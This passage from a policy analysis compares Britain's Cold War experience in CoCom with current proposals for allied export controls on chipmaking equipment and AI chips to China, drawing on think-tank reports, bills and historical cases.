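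British departments also disagreed with one another. *Swimming with the coelacanth* records that some officials thought Ferranti's methods were almost obsolete in the West, while the Ministry of Defence shared the American view of the risk. The ministry could also help exporters. English Electric Valve was able to sell its Isocon valves to the Soviet Union after the ministry calculated that the military versions were by then more advanced.

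Britain had much less success against US re-export controls. Heath had asked Nixon to approve one sale, which a president could do as a favour. In the 1980s Britain was objecting to a law that applied to every ally, and if Washington had exempted Britain, the others would probably have asked for exemptions too.

### Why Britain stayed in CoCom

British officials complained about CoCom for decades, and Macmillan had considered leaving. Official papers from 1970–71, quoted in *Swimming with the coelacanth*, show why Britain stayed. One official wrote that he wanted the "fullest possible opportunities for our exporters", subject only to overriding strategic needs. He expected to get less freedom than he wanted, mainly because of American and Japanese policy. But he preferred CoCom to "a general free-for-all among our competitors", and hoped to use the list reviews to free as many non-strategic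 goods as possible.

According to a 1971 paper on the coming list review, Britain would still control some goods under its own law if CoCom collapsed, but officials thought it would be very difficult to run a fair licensing system. A British firm that lost an order to a foreign competitor would presumably have asked why it had to obey when its competitor did not. The TASS order later showed that this worry was reasonable.

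Leaving CoCom would also have helped ICL little, since the United States could still have withheld American parts. Britain would have lost its power to object to other members' sales, and perhaps some American goodwill on defence and intelligence. The officials who wrote these papers ran the licensing system and may have valued an orderly committee more than manufacturers did. The electronics industry had asked the government to scrap the embargo list, but the government could have done so only by agreeing it with the other members or breaking with them.

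The bargaining was also fairly predictable. The Europeans asked for relaxations. The Americans expected this and opened with tougher demands than they hoped to win. A British official thought the Americans saw Britain as their "most reasonable 'adversary'" in the committee.

### Proposals for a new CoCom, and the objections

Countries that make chipmaking machines now have a similar fear of losing sales to one another's exporters. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even allies worried about China do not want to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

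One proposal is a new committee to succeed COCOM. In *COCOM's daughter?* (2022), Wolf and Weinstein argued that the allies' joint controls on Russia and Belarus had made such a body possible, and that it should deal with human rights as well as security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for a "COCOM 2.0" on the grounds that allies and American companies had no single forum for discussing the effects of US controls.

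More recent proposals are narrower. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in July 2026, recommends a group of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would start with chipmaking equipment and work alongside Wassenaar, where Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. The STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies on equipment, materials and design software. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes a plan the EU has considered to let its member states adopt controls that Russia alone had blocked.

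Others would rely on American power over the supply chain. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking machines to advanced Chinese factories. If allies did not adopt similar rules by a set deadline, the Commerce Department would apply American law to their companies' products. That deadline was 150 days according to FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, and 240 days according to a later account in Just Security.

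CNAS expects this threat to work because chip factories everywhere depend on American technology. It accepts that allies would resent the move, but thinks alliances that have survived recent tariffs would survive this too. It still wants to get allied governments to act, and Just Security supports both bills, so the two camps differ mainly over how much pressure to use.

The Battle Act of 1951, which Just Security cites as a precedent for such pressure, is a weak one because no president ever cut off aid under it. The 1982 pipeline embargo is a closer match. European governments defied it, and Reagan lifted it within five months. The MATCH Act has already provoked a similar reaction. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to it at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to a POLITICO report summarised by the Chinese state agency Xinhua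 in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed".

Some scholars doubt that either approach would achieve much. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom leaked and caused quarrels even though conditions favoured it. They oppose a formal successor because it would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and China. South Korea, for example, might refuse to join and then face American sanctions. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment in research and industry. McFaul (2026) favours selective restrictions in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* and estimates that a complete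 break would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years.

Some in the technology industry go further, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American computing power. Control Data had a similar theory about its Romanian partners in the 1970s. But the Chinese government is spending heavily to end that dependence.

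### How China differs from the Soviet Union

CoCom's members could afford to restrict trade with the Soviet Union because the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of their trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno. China, by contrast, is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, said his company would not be able to recover from losing the Chinese market. Some suppliers also face a less immediate military threat than they did in the Cold War. Soviet forces were stationed in the middle of Europe, but China does not directly threaten the Netherlands or Germany.

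China can also retaliate. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. It has warned South Korean companies not to sell equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that in April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single system. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviet Union never had such power over the semiconductor supply chain. An ally that joins an embargo today risks losing supplies as well as customers. SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) finds that Washington has usually responded to Chinese pressure by condemning it and building closer ties among allies, and has not retaliated directly.

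The Soviet Union struggled to mass-produce the chips it copied, whereas China has a large chip industry that sells in competitive markets. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has used older lithography machines to make fairly advanced processors, though with more defects than TSMC's. In April 2026, CNAS wrote that China still could not produce advanced chips at scale. In June, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* forecast that China's several hundred older machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end chips that year. Both think tanks want tighter controls, so neither had an obvious reason to understate China's chipmaking ability.

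Rhodium Group estimates how much this industry matters. Its figures compare the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 with all the computing power available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

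These are scenarios, and 2030 is a long way off in this field. But they suggest that strict controls would achieve the most if China's own factories did badly. The embargo on the Soviet Union had the same advantage, because Soviet factories usually did badly.

American leadership in chips also has a different basis from its early lead in computers. In the 1950s most American computers by value did military work, and Leese describes how air defence projects produced technology that IBM and Control Data adapted for business. Bunk's *Cold Controls*, a review of Daniels and Krige's book, explains that from the 1980s American policy increasingly treated sales as a way to pay for innovation. AI chips are mainly commercial products, so they would probably not meet CoCom's old test of being used mainly for military purposes, and a ban on selling them costs the manufacturer money it could have spent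 on the next design.

Strict re-export rules can also drive customers away from American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign firms avoided controlled components.

### Agreement among suppliers

The Cold War provides strong evidence for coordinating export controls among allies. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba's machine-tool company had turned down Soviet buyers until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Recent experience also supports coordination. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict lithography machines, but the Netherlands did not control some older models until September 2024. Just Security reports that Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile them.

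It is less clear that governments would accept CoCom's unanimity rule, which would have let the Netherlands block the sales of Nvidia's H200 that Washington allowed in January 2026. Just Security's proposal calls for common standards but does not give allies a veto. Without one, the smaller members would mostly be adopting American rules.

Lind and Mastanduno's objection applies best to a formal regime. The original CoCom had no treaty, and its members hardly admitted that it existed, so they avoided a public choice. Six governments could try the same, but it would be hard to keep quiet about a group that Congress had ordered the State Department to organise.

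### Short lists, often revised

CoCom left its computer limits unchanged for about ten years, by which time British exporters needed licences for programmable calculators. The lesson that control lists need frequent revision is therefore sound. The United States already applies it to chips, having revised its rules at least once a year since 2022.

Keeping the list short is harder. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special licences, grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. Lind and Mastanduno explain that such lists tend to grow because civilian industry supports the armed forces, officials use the controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians compete to look tough. A former Biden official told them he had fought every day to limit the controls'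 scope.

Governments that bargain with export controls can remove items from the control list for the wrong reasons. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip in August 2025, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. Export controls also served unrelated political aims during the Cold War, both in Kissinger's advice on the French factory and in Carter's refusal of the TASS computer. These cases contradict CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, which contrasts the H20 decision with a past in which governments never used export controls as bargaining chips.

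The Ministry of Defence's test for the Isocon valves is a better rule. It compared the item for sale with what Western forces already had. The American policy of January 2026 is similar in that it allows the H200 but not the newer B200. But the comparison also has to include what the buyer can make for itself, because an older chip can still be better than anything available in China.

### Know-how before products

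The case for controlling know-how first is stronger for chips than it was for most computers. CNAS argues that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a chipmaking machine lets its owner keep producing them. Samuels made much the same argument about Ferranti's factory in 1972. But the Soviet memory plant at Yerevan failed even though it had Japanese equipment and full documentation, so a buyer also needs good materials and management. China is more likely to have both than the Soviet Union was.

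Controls on servicing are promising. CNAS reports that experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography machines running without foreign technicians, and argues that Chinese engineers learn from watching those technicians. According to Leese, the Bucy panel had a similar fear in 1976. It worried more that the Soviets would learn to design computers by operating and maintaining them than that they would take one apart and copy it. A supplier can stop sending technicians, just as ICL could have withheld spare parts from Serpukhov.

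Governments cannot take back knowledge that engineers already have. Galeev and Sastry note that the Soviet Union rarely managed to recruit foreign specialists, whereas China has hired people from ASML and TSMC. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Huawei has a chip-equipment research centre in Shanghai with about 30,000 employees, many recruited from leading foreign toolmakers.

### Checking how buyers use computing power

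AI chips are much harder to monitor than the computers at Serpukhov. They are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox, and journalists have reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally after Trump tightened controls in 2025. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes the smuggling mainly to officials' inability to track chips in large numbers. Galeev and Sastry support a registry that would record where each exported chip is. A registry would make missing chips easier to notice, but it would not show what lawful Chinese owners were using their chips to compute. China also has less reason than the Soviet Union had to admit foreign inspectors, because it can make its own chips.

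Rented computing power is a better match for the Serpukhov safeguards because a data centre operator can record how long each customer uses the chips and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The American licensing rule of November 2026 could make such checks a condition of large rentals.

The old weaknesses would remain, because usage records show little about a calculation's purpose and an operator has a reason to overlook misuse by a good customer.

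### Compensating allies for lost sales

*Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park 2026) argues that the United States must offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies. The British cases do not test this directly, because there is no sign that anyone compensated ICL or Ferranti for lost orders. American aid in CoCom's early years came closer to compensation, but under the Battle Act Washington could threaten to cut it off as well as offer it as a reward.

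By the 1970s Washington was compensating Britain mainly by approving its sales. This helped keep an ally in CoCom, but it also let embargoed goods through. The Biden administration made a similar choice when it gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China. Other forms of compensation would not weaken the controls. Just Security cites an American agreement with Taiwan that offers better access to the US market in exchange for matching export rules.

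Equal treatment may matter as much as compensation. CNAS thinks growing demand for AI chips makes the loss of Chinese revenue manageable for toolmakers, but that allies will find that loss hard to accept while American companies sell chips to China. Renée Short made much the same complaint on Ferranti's behalf in 1972.

### Britain's smaller role

In 1969 Britain had a large computer manufacturer, a vote in CoCom and a believable threat to sell without permission. None of these has a close equivalent today, and Just Security's proposed group of six leaves Britain out. Britain's influence began to decline before CoCom closed. *Swimming with the coelacanth* finds that by 1991 the United States and Japan were negotiating the supercomputer rules and only consulting Britain and other European countries.

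The Netherlands is now closer to Britain's old position. Its national champion, ASML, has customers in China, and the Dutch government objects to American claims of authority over the company's exports. The Netherlands should be in a stronger position than Britain was, because nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines, while Soviet buyers could choose among several computer suppliers. Even so, a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to restrict sales to China only "under significant duress".

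Britain would have more to offer a new group that controlled more than equipment. Under the proposal in Just Security, the group's six members would eventually coordinate controls across the whole semiconductor supply chain, including chip design. Britain could then ask for a seat because its export law already applies to Arm's processor designs.
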